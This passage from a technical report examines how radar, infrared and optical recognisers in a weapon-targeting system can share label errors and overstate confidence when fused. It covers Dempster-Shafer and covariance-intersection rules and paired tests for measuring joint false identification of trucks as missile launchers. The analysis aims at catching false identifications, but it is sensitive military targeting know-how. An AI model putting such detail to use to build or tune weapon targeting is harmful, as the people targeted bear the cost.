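| Trucks that both sensors report | 224 | 24 |
| Joint false identification | 2.2% | 0.25% |
| Probability of a launcher when both agree | 27% | 92% |

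A buyer who took the 0.25% from the test and applied the road's true ratio of trucks to launchers would expect agreement between the sensors to be right 76% of the time, but the real figure is about 27%. If the test used the road's mix of traffic, the supplier could report 92%, because the test would count the 200 tankers as correctly detected launchers. The true correlation between the sensors' errors is about 0.28, but the test would show zero.

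The result holds even if the recognisers learn the mistake imperfectly. If each identified these tankers as launchers only 90% of the time, as it does real launchers, the probability would be about 30%. If the tankers were much rarer, making up 0.2% of trucks, the harm would be smaller, and the recognisers would be right about 64% of the time when they agreed.

More training images with the same labels would make the recognisers repeat the mistake more reliably. Methods for coping with wrong labels may not help either. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) notes that fully accurate radar labels are hard to ensure and that networks overfit to the wrong ones, and it proposes a way to correct them during training. Such a method can draw on the correctly labelled tankers if only a few are mislabelled, but if every tanker of one type carries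 the same wrong label, the training set contains no evidence of the error.

Mistakes in copying labels between images are less dangerous for a system that requires its recognisers to agree. The misalignment between radar and optical images that Wu and colleagues describe could attach a launcher's label to the radar echo of the truck beside it. The radar recogniser would then train on a wrong label, but the camera's recogniser would still have the right label for both vehicles.

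### Training a radar recogniser with optical images

Two recognisers can share information even when each has its own images and labels. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) used optical images to train a radar recogniser that then worked without a camera. They built it on DINOv3, which Meta trained on 1.7 billion images. DINOv3 is a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks.

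Their data came from UNICORNv2, a collection of about 450,000 radar images and as many optical ones, taken from an aircraft over Dayton, Ohio. The images are spread very unevenly across ten classes of civilian vehicle. The radar training set has 364,291 images of sedans but only 353 of articulated lorries. The test set has 77 images of each class.

The method has three steps. DINOv3 turns each optical image into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that describes its content. Averaging the vectors for one class gives a prototype, a single vector that stands for, say, all buses. A second copy of DINOv3, with small trainable additions, then learns to classify radar images while placing each one near the optical prototype for its class. Training minimises

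0.4 × classification loss + 0.6 × (1 − cosine similarity)

where the classification loss falls as the network gives the labelled class a higher probability. The cosine similarity is 1 when the radar image's vector points in the same direction as the prototype. No radar image needs a matching photograph, but both sensors must use the same list of classes.

| Training method | Accuracy on ten classes |
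|---|---|
| DINOv3 unchanged, with a new classifier on top | 26.9% |
| DINOv3 adapted using radar images alone | 29.8% |
| Adapted using artificial, evenly spaced prototypes | 29.3% |
| Adapted to match the overall distribution of optical vectors | 31.8% |
| Adapted using optical prototypes | 33.3% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The optical prototypes raised the score by 3.5 percentage points over training on radar alone, while the artificial ones did not raise it. This suggests that the gain came from information in the optical images rather than from spreading the classes apart. Results varied by one to two points between runs, so the lead over the method in the fourth row is uncertain.

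That explanation of the gain also gives a buyer reason for concern. The prototypes transfer the similarities between vehicles in camera images. Those for pickups and sedans are only 6.5 degrees apart, while those for flatbed trucks and motorcycles are 56.9 degrees apart. If tankers and launchers look alike from above, their prototypes will also be close together, and training could pull their radar vectors together even if their echoes differ. The classification loss would push the vectors apart, and the study does not show which effect would be stronger.

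The recogniser trained on radar images alone also started from DINOv3. If a buyer pairs it with a camera recogniser built on the same model, the supplier could truthfully say that the two were adapted with no training images in common, even though both started from DINOv3. Hirsch and colleagues measured only the radar recogniser's accuracy and did not test a camera recogniser on the same vehicles to count how often both were wrong.

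Backgrounds can also lead recognisers to share mistakes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in radar images of 40 vehicle types, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The background became misleading in scenes not seen in training, where a network given whole images was right 22.8% of the time and one given only the vehicle was right 30.8% of the time.

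Shaya tested only radar, but in a paired dataset the camera and the radar view the same place. If every launcher in the training set stood on a concrete pad, both recognisers could learn to associate the pad with launchers. That association would improve their scores on test images from the same sites, but both could then mistake a fuel truck parked on a pad for a launcher.

### Vehicles missing from the list

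A recogniser that must choose from a fixed list of classes cannot correctly label a vehicle whose class is not on the list. If it were trained on DroneVehicle, whose classes are car, truck, bus, van and freight car, it would have to label a missile launcher as one of those. If its list contained only military vehicles, it would have to give an unfamiliar tanker a military label.

Shaya tested a milder version of this problem. The network was trained on images of all 40 vehicle types, thirty of them from angles of 15 and 60 degrees and the other ten only from the shallower 15 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, it recognised the ten types only 9.0% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the thirty, compared with the 75% expected from guessing evenly among all 40. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the types had training images at 60 degrees. The network seems to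 have learned that an image taken from a steep angle must show one of the vehicle types it was trained on at that angle.

The network correctly recognised the thirty types 68.6% of the time at the steep angle, so someone who tested only those types would have had no warning about the others. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, but the published results show only how often the network chose each class, not how confident it was.

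If two sensors' recognisers are trained on the same list of labels, neither can correctly classify a vehicle that isn't on it. With a long list, they can choose different wrong labels, but a long vehicle with many axles and a large engine may be closest to "launcher" on both sensors, in which case they would nearly always agree on that wrong label. Adding a class called "other" helps only if its training examples resemble the vehicles the system will encounter.

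### What sharing gains

Without borrowed labels, many builders would have hardly any. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of SAR target recognition studies still use MSTAR, a 1990s dataset of ten vehicle types. They spent nearly two years building its much larger successor. Copying labels from optical images lets a team produce hundreds of thousands of radar labels without hiring radar experts to make each one.

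Sharing labels can also improve the recognisers. When a vehicle was labelled in only one sensor's image, Sun and colleagues copied the label to the other. This and a scheme for weighting uncertain labels raised mAP from 47.9% to 49.4% for visible images and from 59.2% to 59.5% for infrared. The scheme gives less weight to vehicle positions copied from infrared to visible, but it gives copied classes full weight, so a wrong class would also count in full.

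These gains are real and may be all that matters for a system that uses one sensor, but a system that relies on agreement between recognisers has more to lose from sharing. Suppose that sharing cuts each recogniser's error rate on trucks from 5% to 3%. If the errors were independent, joint false identification would fall from 0.25% to 0.09%. Shared mistakes on only 0.16% of trucks would cancel that improvement. None of these studies measures how often two sensors' recognisers err on the same object, so a buyer cannot tell from them whether sharing would benefit a system that relies on agreement.

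### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to record who or what assigned each label, from which sensor's image, and whether anyone copied or corrected it later. The record should also name any foundation model behind the recogniser. A buyer can then ask what share of the radar and infrared labels come from the same original judgement, and whether the test labels do too. Builders can easily collect this information while labelling, but may be unable to reconstruct it years later.

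For their hidden test images, Paolo and colleagues added the judgements of human analysts to the automated labels. But the analysts often could not tell by eye whether a vessel was a fishing boat, so those labels still came from AIS and from the network that analyses vessel movements. The winning entry in a competition on this dataset scored 0.84 out of 1 for separating fishing boats from other vessels, measured against the AIS-based labels. The movement network is reportedly 99% accurate, so agreement with the labels may be close to actual accuracy here, but a buyer would need the same kind of figure for launcher labels.

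If the labels have a common origin, a second team can label one sensor's images without seeing the first team's answers. In the tanker example, correct radar labels would reduce the radar's error rate on those tankers to its usual 5%. The rate of joint false identification would fall from 2.2% to about 0.35%, and the probability of a launcher would rise from 27% to 70%. If the tankers were also hard to recognise on radar, with a 41% error rate, that probability would rise only to 43%. Finding the actual benefit requires experiments that train recognisers on separate data and measure how often they err together.

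The second team will disagree with the first about some vehicles, and the builders should keep a list of those cases. Researchers who work with DroneVehicle tend to treat such disagreements as a defect and merge the two sets of labels before training. Merging may well help the recogniser, but it also removes a warning that one of the labels is wrong.

Two teams labelling from images can make the same mistake, so somebody needs to check a sample of the labels against the vehicles themselves. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a collection in which a radar flew around vehicles of known make and model in three car parks. In *A challenge problem for SAR based GMTI in urban environments*, the target was a car carrying a GPS receiver that recorded its movements. In both cases, the correct answer came from the vehicle rather than from interpreting an image.

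Such a check need not cover the whole dataset. If 2% of trucks carry the wrong label, a random sample of 150 trucks has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled truck. At 0.2%, the sample would need about 1,500. Checking vehicles labelled "launcher" may be much quicker if the dataset has the road's mix of traffic, because two-thirds of them would be tankers and the first few inspections would probably reveal the problem. In a training set with equal numbers of trucks and launchers, only about 2% of them would be tankers. Getting access to the vehicles is harder, since testers cannot inspect an enemy launcher seen in a satellite image up close. They can use captured or retired launchers and ordinary civilian trucks, and the trucks matter more for false identification.

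Finally, testers should include types of vehicle that are missing from every training set. The car park collection had seven such "confuser" vehicles for some of the radar's flights. For the desert road, they might be cranes, cement mixers and unfamiliar tankers, and testers should record how often both sensors classify the same one as a launcher. Testers must hold back whole types, because a new photograph of a familiar tanker doesn't test how the sensors classify an unfamiliar one. The number of types also limits what testers can conclude. If the sensors never jointly misidentify any of 30 randomly chosen types, they could still do so for almost 10% of the types on the road, even if testers took a thousand images of each.

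Fielded systems usually have the angle of each image, so Shaya suggests that they pass a case to an analyst when the training set has no images of a candidate class from a similar angle. This check would take little extra work and would catch many of the errors in Shaya's experiment. It would not catch a vehicle whose class is not on the list, because the software can check angles only for listed classes.

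## Choosing and checking the fusion method

Even if engineers train each recogniser on a separate set of labels, the software that combines the results can overstate how strongly agreement between them supports an identification. To combine several reports into one probability, a fusion formula must assume something about how the reports are related. If that assumption is wrong, the operator may see a probability that is far too high even though every sensor is working normally. A neural network that merges the sensors' features needs no such formula, but it may end up making no use of one of the sensors.

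### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The simplest method multiplies the starting odds by each sensor's likelihood ratio, as in the truck example, where it gave 76%. A sensor with no report has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the result. The formula assumes conditional independence, so it still gives 76% if the sensors tend to err on the same scenes and the true figure is 32%.

Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe a way to relax the assumption that features are independent. They warn that this assumption may degrade performance when features are strongly correlated. The Johns Hopkins University team wanted an interceptor to pick out a missile's re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead, from the other objects flying with it. The interceptor would combine features from a ground radar and its own infrared seeker.

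One cause of correlation is the angle from which a sensor views an object. A cylinder seen end-on looks short, and its echo changes too, so two features can mislead for the same reason. Write a for the object's class, b for the viewing angle, and c and d for two measured features. The naive formula is

P(c, d | a) = P(c | a) × P(d | a)

The alternative treats the features as independent only at a given angle, and then averages over the angles:

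P(c, d | a) = sum over b of P(c | a, b) × P(d | a, b) × P(b)

The team compared the two formulas on simulated radar features of a cone and a cylinder. Both distinguished the shapes accurately, but the one that included the angle did better, even with fewer features. The best configuration used four features and picked the cone 99.9% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team trained and tested on the same noise-free data. The comparison also left out infrared, so it does not show how closely radar and infrared features are related.

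Maurer and colleagues add that naive formulas often outperform more complex ones. This offers limited reassurance for a weapon, because a formula can rank objects correctly while badly inflating their probabilities. Correct ranking is enough to pick the more cone-like of two objects, but a system that reports every vehicle above a 70% threshold needs accurate probabilities.

The same correction works for the trucks if b stands for whether a scene is hard or easy. The display then shows 32% instead of 76%. The sensors make as many mistakes as before, but the operator sees a realistic figure. To apply the correction, engineers have to identify the shared cause and measure each sensor's error rate with and without it. The formula would still not account for a cause that nobody had thought of, such as a wrong label copied from one sensor's training images to the other's.

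### Dempster-Shafer combination

Dempster-Shafer theory allows a sensor to leave part of its belief unassigned. A recogniser with a blurred image might give 0.6 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "truck", and leave 0.3 as "unsure". Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, set out the rule for combining two sensors. If b₁ and b₂ are their beliefs in a class, and u₁ and u₂ are their unsure shares, then

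combined belief = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (1 − C)

combined unsure share = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

C is the conflict, the sum of the products of the sensors' beliefs in different classes. Dividing by 1 − C discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The rule assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose the software receives the blurred-image report twice and treats the copy as a report from a second sensor. The sum for "launcher" is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72, and the conflict is 0.12. Belief in a launcher rises from 0.60 to 0.82, while the unsure share falls from 0.30 to 0.10. A third copy would raise the belief to 0.92 without any new observation of the truck.

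The rule can also give odd results when sensors disagree. If the radar gives 0.9 to "launcher", the infrared imager gives 0.9 to "truck", and each has an unsure share of 0.1, the rule returns 0.47 for each class and an unsure share of only 0.05, half of either sensor's. As Golovchits and colleagues note, conflict does not raise the unsure share, because the rule multiplies the two shares. With a third class, the result can be absurd. If the radar gives 0.9 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "crane", and the imager gives 0.9 to "truck" and 0.1 to "crane", the rule assigns all belief to "crane", the only class that neither sensor excluded. A display that uses this rule should therefore show the conflict as well as the result.

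The software that Golovchits and colleagues tested fell back on the sensor with the most certain output when the conflict exceeded 0.9. That may be sensible for detecting drones, but in a weapon that is supposed to require agreement between sensors, it would drop that requirement when they disagree most.

The extra complexity did not clearly improve accuracy in their test, which used video, sound and radio signals to tell whether a drone was present. With noise added to the video and sound, Dempster-Shafer combination was right 97.5% of the time and averaging the sensors' probabilities was right 97.2% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, since the 1,320 test segments came from only 33 recordings. With noise in all three sensors, accuracy fell to 63.9% and 65.7% respectively, about what a program would score by always answering "drone". Dempster-Shafer's confidence figures also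 became less reliable. The average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 9 percentage points in the milder test to 33 with all three sensors noisy, while the gap for averaging fell from 25 to 15.

### Covariance intersection

Fusion software also combines estimates of where a vehicle is. If two position errors are independent, the usual formula for the combined uncertainty σ is

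1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Combining two independent estimates, each accurate to 30 metres, gives one accurate to about 21 metres. If the second is a copy of the first, the true uncertainty is still 30 metres. Treating nine copies of one estimate as independent would reduce the stated uncertainty to 10 metres. On a busy road, software could use that false precision to rule out the truck next to the one it has chosen.

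Covariance intersection is a method for estimates whose correlation nobody knows. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

x = P[wP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹x₂]

Here x is a position, P is a matrix that describes how uncertain the position is in each direction, and w is a number from 0 to 1 that the software chooses to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. Combining an estimate with a copy of itself now leaves an uncertainty of 30 metres unchanged. Combining sensors with different strengths still reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a radar is accurate to 10 metres in distance but only 100 metres sideways, and a camera is accurate to 100 metres in distance and 10 metres sideways. The combined estimate is accurate to 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 metres if the errors were known to be independent.

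The method never understates uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as each sensor reports its own uncertainty correctly. But it applies to positions, not classes. A similar rule for classes raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. With equal powers, two reports with ratios of 18 give √18 × √18 = 18, so the probability of a launcher stays at 15%, as after one report. That is right if the second report is a copy of the first, but too low if it comes from a real second sensor, whose agreement would justify 32% or even 76%. No formula can give the right figure unless somebody has measured how far the sensors' errors coincide.

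### How a neural network comes to rely on one sensor

In a network that merges features, one branch turns the camera's data into a list of numbers and another does the same for the radar. A later layer combines the two lists, and a classifier uses the result to predict the target's class. The network learns how the sensors were related in the training data rather than assuming they are independent, so its output is reliable only where the same relation holds.

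Training changes each part of the network according to how much the change would reduce the remaining errors. Suppose most of the training images show vehicles in daylight, and the camera branch soon classifies 95% of them correctly. Few errors are left for the radar branch to learn from, so its features stay poor and the mixing layer gives them little weight. Tests on similar daytime images will still show high accuracy, even though nearly all the evidence comes from one of the two sensors. The probability that a launcher report on the desert road is correct may therefore be closer to 15% than 76%.

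Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that the program's design can have the same effect. They tested five fusion programs on recorded driving data, disturbing either the camera images or the radar data but never both. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances.

The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar disturbances were false distances, missing radar points and added false points. The table gives the results at the strongest setting of each disturbance. For RADIANT and CRN it shows mAP (higher is better), and for the others it shows the average error in distance (lower is better). Zhou and colleagues give two sets of camera results for RC-PDA,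 and the table uses the more accurate set.

| Disturbance | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | RC-PDA (error) | Cam&mmWave (error) | DORN (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None, camera tests** | 0.363 | 0.473 | 0.83 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 | 1.91 | 10.53 | 4.68 |
| Median blur | 0.271 | 0.353 | 2.43 | 10.14 | 5.04 |
| Bilateral blur | 0.285 | 0.373 | 1.99 | 5.80 | 4.17 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 | 2.28 | 10.42 | 10.33 |
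| Horizontal motion blur | 0.271 | 0.353 | 1.90 | 9.11 | 5.36 |
| Radial motion blur | 0.271 | 0.354 | 2.85 | 9.86 | 6.05 |
| Rotational motion blur | 0.271 | 0.358 | 2.42 | 9.03 | 10.80 |
| Extra lens | 0.270 | 0.366 | 1.75 | 7.74 | 4.20 |
| **None, radar tests** | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.88 | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 | 1.07 | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 | 0.92 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
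| 50% more points, all false | 0.372 | 0.537 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 2.29 |

The camera and radar tests started from different undisturbed scores, so each result is comparable only with its own baseline. Disturbing the camera cut detection scores by 21% to 26% and multiplied distance errors by 1.7 to 5.2. Milder camera disturbances did much of the same damage. The weakest vertical motion blur cut RADIANT's detection score by 20% and made Cam&mmWave's distance error 3.5 times as large. Disturbing the radar never cut a detection score by more than 8% or raised a distance error by more than 21%.

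Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs use radar. A camera image covers the whole scene in detail, while these car radars return only sparse points. The object detectors commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. They also give less weight to low-confidence radar points.

Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detection scores by less than 3%. This may look like robustness, but it also suggests that good radar data had little influence. If the software identifies a launcher from the camera image and discards any radar data that does not fit, the radar data can hardly contradict the camera, and its apparent agreement is very weak evidence that the object is not a fuel truck.

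The size of the imbalance may not carry over to targeting. SAR produces a full image, so a network could make more use of it than of scattered radar points. The camera disturbances may also have been harsher than the radar ones, as there is no common scale for comparing a blurred image with a missing radar point. All the disturbances were simulated and were meant to lower overall performance, not to make the programs mistake one class for another. Only one sensor was disturbed at a time, so the results do not show what happens when fog, vibration or an attacker affects both.

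### Removing one sensor at a time

A more direct way to find out what a sensor contributes is to take it away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, did this with networks that merge optical and SAR satellite images. They define a sensor's usefulness to a given network as

usefulness = loss with that sensor blanked − loss with both sensors

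where the loss measures how wrong the output is. A positive result means the sensor helps and a result near zero means it is redundant. If the result is negative, the network would have done better without the sensor.

The table shows mAP, in per cent, for a network called CFT on two datasets. M4-SAR is the satellite benchmark mentioned earlier, and SpaceNet6-OTD covers oil tanks. In some versions, the team blanked one sensor in 40% of the training examples so the network would learn to work without it. They also tried a router, a small component that scales each sensor's features before the network mixes them.

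| Dataset and version of CFT | Both sensors | SAR only | Optical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4-SAR, trained on complete pairs | 87.6 | 17.9 | 35.3 |
| M4-SAR, trained with blanks | 74.6 | 22.4 | 42.8 |
| M4-SAR, trained with blanks and a router | 87.8 | 31.7 | 57.3 |
| SpaceNet6-OTD, trained on complete pairs | 97.5 | 19.8 | 83.6 |
| SpaceNet6-OTD, trained with blanks | 94.8 | 41.5 | 88.7 |
| SpaceNet6-OTD, trained with blanks and a router | 97.6 | 79.2 | 97.1 |

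Blanking a sensor measures how far one particular network depends on it, not how much the sensor could contribute. On the oil tanks, the network trained on complete pairs scored 19.8% from SAR alone, while the last version scored 79.2% from the same images. The first network had not been trained on blank optical images and could not handle them, as Zhang and colleagues warn. The last row also shows that a second sensor may add little, since optical images alone scored 97.1% and SAR raised that by only half a point.

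Adding a second sensor can also make results worse. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a network did worse with both sensors than with the better one alone. For networks trained with blanks, this happened on 21% to 29% of the M4-SAR images, and adding a router reduced the range to 13% to 17%. The comparison relies on hindsight, since nobody using the system in the field would know which sensor was better for a given image.

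Some suppliers may offer the network's internal weights as proof that it uses both sensors. In this study, a router's weights correlated with the sensors' measured usefulness at 0.45 to 0.66, so the weights are a rough guide at best. Zhang and colleagues say that the weights do not measure a sensor's reliability.

### Misalignment, clock errors and delayed frames

Before software can combine two measurements, it has to align them in space and time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways this goes wrong in cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Vibration shifts one sensor relative to another, and heat changes a radar's calibration. Software may attach the wrong time to a frame, lose it, or deliver it late or out of order. Gradual drift is especially hard to notice because the system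 keeps running while its sensors slowly go out of alignment.

Small pointing or timing errors can make the system confuse one vehicle with another. At 10 kilometres, a pointing error of 0.3 degrees moves a detection by 52 metres, about the distance between trucks in the earlier example. Possenti and colleagues provide software that simulates radar frames arriving between 0.25 and 2 seconds late. In 2 seconds, a truck travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres. If the trucks are 50 metres apart, a launcher's delayed echo appears only 10 metres ahead of the fuel truck behind it, and the system may attach the echo to that truck.

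Software can correct a constant offset between two sensors by shifting all of one sensor's detections until they fit the other's. Maurer and colleagues describe such an offset between a radar's tracks and an interceptor's, caused by errors in the interceptor's position and pointing. In a convoy of evenly spaced trucks, however, the detections fit almost as well when they are misaligned by one truck.

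Misalignment also reduces the value of merged features. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the SAR images by 16 pixels without otherwise changing them, one network's mAP fell from 58.2% to 43.2%. The mAP of a version with a router fell less, from 64.1% to 53.8%, partly because the router roughly halved the weight of the SAR features. This is sensible if accuracy is the aim, but it makes the system rely more on one sensor without alerting the operator.

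One of the faults that Possenti and colleagues simulate is a frozen feed, in which a failed camera repeats its last good frame. If the fusion software treats every frame as new evidence, it counts one image many times and displays a probability that is too high.

Faults in a component that all the sensors share are harder to detect. On an aircraft, one navigation unit may supply the position from which the software locates everything the sensors detect. If that position is wrong by 50 metres, the radar and the infrared imager both place the launcher where the next truck is, so they still agree. At 200 metres per second, a clock error of a quarter of a second between the navigation unit and the sensors also shifts the location by 50 metres. Checking the sensors against a landmark at a known position will reveal either fault, which comparing them with each other cannot do.

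Possenti and colleagues illustrate what the faults look like but do not measure their effect on detection. Their software also treats each sensor's data separately, so testers studying a shared fault would themselves have to apply matching errors to both sensors' data.

### Early or late fusion

Early fusion, at the data or feature level, can use patterns that neither sensor reveals alone. Suppose launchers carry a hot generator at the rear, while refrigerated lorries carry a hot cooling unit just behind the cab. The infrared image shows a hot patch but not which end of the vehicle it is on, and the radar image shows which end the cab is at but does not record heat. A recogniser using either image alone might be unable to tell a launcher from a lorry, while a network that merged features from both images could.

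The drawback is that the sensors no longer produce separate results. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a layer has mixed the two sets of features, no part of its output comes from only one sensor.

Late fusion, at the decision level, keeps disagreement between recognisers visible but discards everything they leave out of their results, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out the most. Suppose each recogniser gives a strong launcher report for 70% of launchers and 1% of trucks, and a weak one for 20% of launchers and 4% of trucks. These add up to the familiar 90% and 5%. If the errors are independent, two strong reports mean a 98% probability of a launcher, while two weak ones mean only 20%. If the recognisers passed on only the word "launcher", the probability would be 76% in both cases. Passing on the scores recovers much of this information and still keeps the recognisers' answers separate.

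Late fusion may still be less accurate. In another test, Golovchits and colleagues tracked drones with visible and infrared cameras. A system that merged features scored 64.3 out of 100 on the visible images, while two that combined separate results scored 55.9 and 56.6. The team had also changed how the recognisers expressed their confidence, so the fusion method may not explain the whole difference.

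For a buyer who needs two sensors to provide independent evidence, late fusion with scores is the better starting point, because someone can then test whether the evidence is independent. Early fusion makes more sense for finding candidates that a person or another sensor will check. The label "late fusion" does not guarantee a separate result for each sensor. Zhou and colleagues use it for DORN because DORN joins the sensors' features late in the network, but DORN never produces separate results. To check for them, the buyer should ask to see the radar's own result for one particular truck.

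### Testing the fusion step

Testers can start by removing each sensor in turn and counting the launchers and trucks the system reports, keeping the two counts separate. A system that relies on both sensors might report 81 of 100 launchers and 25 of 10,000 trucks. If it reports about 90 launchers and 500 trucks, and the figures hardly change without the radar, it is in effect an infrared system. A single average score could hide this, because a radar may help to find launchers without helping to reject trucks. Removing the radar shows how much this network depends on it. To learn how much the radar could contribute, the supplier would have to train a second network without it and compare the two.

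Testers can learn more from conflicting inputs. For example, they can pair an infrared recording of a launcher with a radar recording of a fuel truck, then do the reverse, matching the viewing angle and position as closely as possible.

| Infrared recording | Radar recording | System that requires agreement | Network that follows infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Launcher | Launcher | Launcher |
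| Launcher | Fuel truck | No launcher report | Launcher |
| Fuel truck | Launcher | No launcher report | Fuel truck |
| Fuel truck | Fuel truck | No launcher report | Fuel truck |

Both systems look equally good in the first and last rows, and an ordinary trial consists almost entirely of such cases. The middle rows show which sensor determines the decision. Testers can make 625 mixed pairs of each kind from 25 launcher recordings and 25 truck recordings, but the evidence still comes from only 50 vehicles. They should not treat the pairs as 625 separate trials.

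Testers can easily check how the software handles repeated and delayed data. They can send the same report twice under different message numbers, freeze one sensor's feed, or delay it by a second. The displayed probability should not rise in any of these cases. Testers should also shift both sensors' positions by the same amount and check whether any part of the system detects the shift.

Finally, the system should record each sensor's own class and score before fusion, as well as the combined result. With late fusion, this takes almost no extra work. With early fusion, the supplier has to train a separate recogniser for each sensor and run it alongside the merged network, which takes more computing power and development time. Somebody must also decide what happens when the merged network classifies a target as a launcher and one of the separate recognisers classifies it as a truck. Holding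 fire would mean not engaging some launchers that can be recognised only from the merged features, and those launchers may be the reason the buyer chose early fusion.

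## Measuring whether the sensors' errors coincide

If a system records each sensor's own result before fusion, testers can count how often two sensors make the same mistake. A buyer can then use that count instead of assuming that the sensors' errors are independent, which is the assumption behind the 76% figure. The arithmetic is simple, but the test needs many trucks, and studies of sensor fusion rarely report such a test.

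### The paired test

Testers show the same vehicles to every sensor, in the same scenes and at nearly the same time, and record each recogniser's result. They need to determine each vehicle's class by checking the vehicle itself, because test labels that share the training labels' mistakes would hide some joint errors. They then sort the results for trucks into a two-by-two table. Suppose a trial with 1,000 trucks gives these counts.

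| | Infrared reports a launcher | Infrared reports a truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radar reports a launcher** | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| **Radar reports a truck** | 33 | 917 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Each sensor errs on 5% of the trucks. If the errors were independent, both sensors would err on about 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 trucks, but they do so on 17, a joint false identification rate of 1.7%. The error correlation also comes straight from the table. Multiply the two counts on which the sensors agree, subtract the product of the two on which they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

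ρ = (17 × 917 − 33 × 33) / √(50 × 950 × 50 × 950) = 14,500 / 47,500 ≈ 0.31

Launchers need a separate table. If the trial also includes 100 launchers, both sensors might report 81 of them, each might report 9 that the other misses, and both might miss 1. The correlation between their misses is then zero, even though the two sensors often make the same mistake about trucks.

On the road with 100 trucks for every launcher, sensors that agree on a launcher are right about 32% of the time. A second trial could easily give 12 or 22 joint errors instead of 17. The 95% confidence interval for the joint error rate is 1.0% to 2.7%, so the 32% figure could be anywhere from 23% to 45%. The interval for the correlation is roughly 0.18 to 0.43.

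*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to calculate such an interval. A program draws 1,000 trucks at random from the trial's records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. The paper's measure, error consistency, equals the correlation when both sensors have the same error rate. In that case, a value of 0.31 is what testers would see if the infrared recogniser copied the radar's success or failure on 31% of trucks and erred independently on the rest.

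Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with classifiers that are right about 75% of the time and no more than 90%, because error consistency is unstable when errors are rare. Recognisers that err on only 5% of trucks therefore need a test with more trials. If one sensor makes no errors, error consistency is zero whatever the other sensor does. A supplier could truthfully report that zero after a test that was too easy to show whether the sensors' errors coincide.

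### Networks that read letters and digits

The Knight–Leveson experiment tested programs written by people. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether neural networks also fail together, because developers of self-driving cars hoped to use redundancy to reduce testing. They trained pairs of small networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair could share their training images, their architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method for choosing their starting weights. The team trained each kind of pair ten times. Every network received half of the training images, so networks that shared images did not have more to learn from.

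| What the two networks shared | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Images only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and starting method only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Using separate training images lowered the correlation, but statistical tests still rejected independence for every pair. Networks trained on separate images were also less accurate. The published averages imply that the two letter networks were both wrong on about 6.5% of images whether or not they shared training images, and that for photographs the figure rose from about 23% with shared images to 26% with separate ones. The lower correlation did not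 reduce joint errors here, so a buyer should ask for the joint error rate as well as the correlation.

The team then sorted the images into eight equal groups according to how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was close to 1 where the networks were most confident. For letter networks with separate images, it fell to about 0.27 where they were least confident. The confident groups presumably contained few errors, and some of those may have come from wrong labels in the dataset. Even so, requiring higher confidence from both sensors may not remove their shared mistakes.

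Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by penalising each network during training for leaning towards the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty brought the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The heaviest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Even with no correlation, two networks that each err on 28% of images would both be wrong on about 8% of them, which is worse than the ordinary pair's combined error rate of 6.5%.

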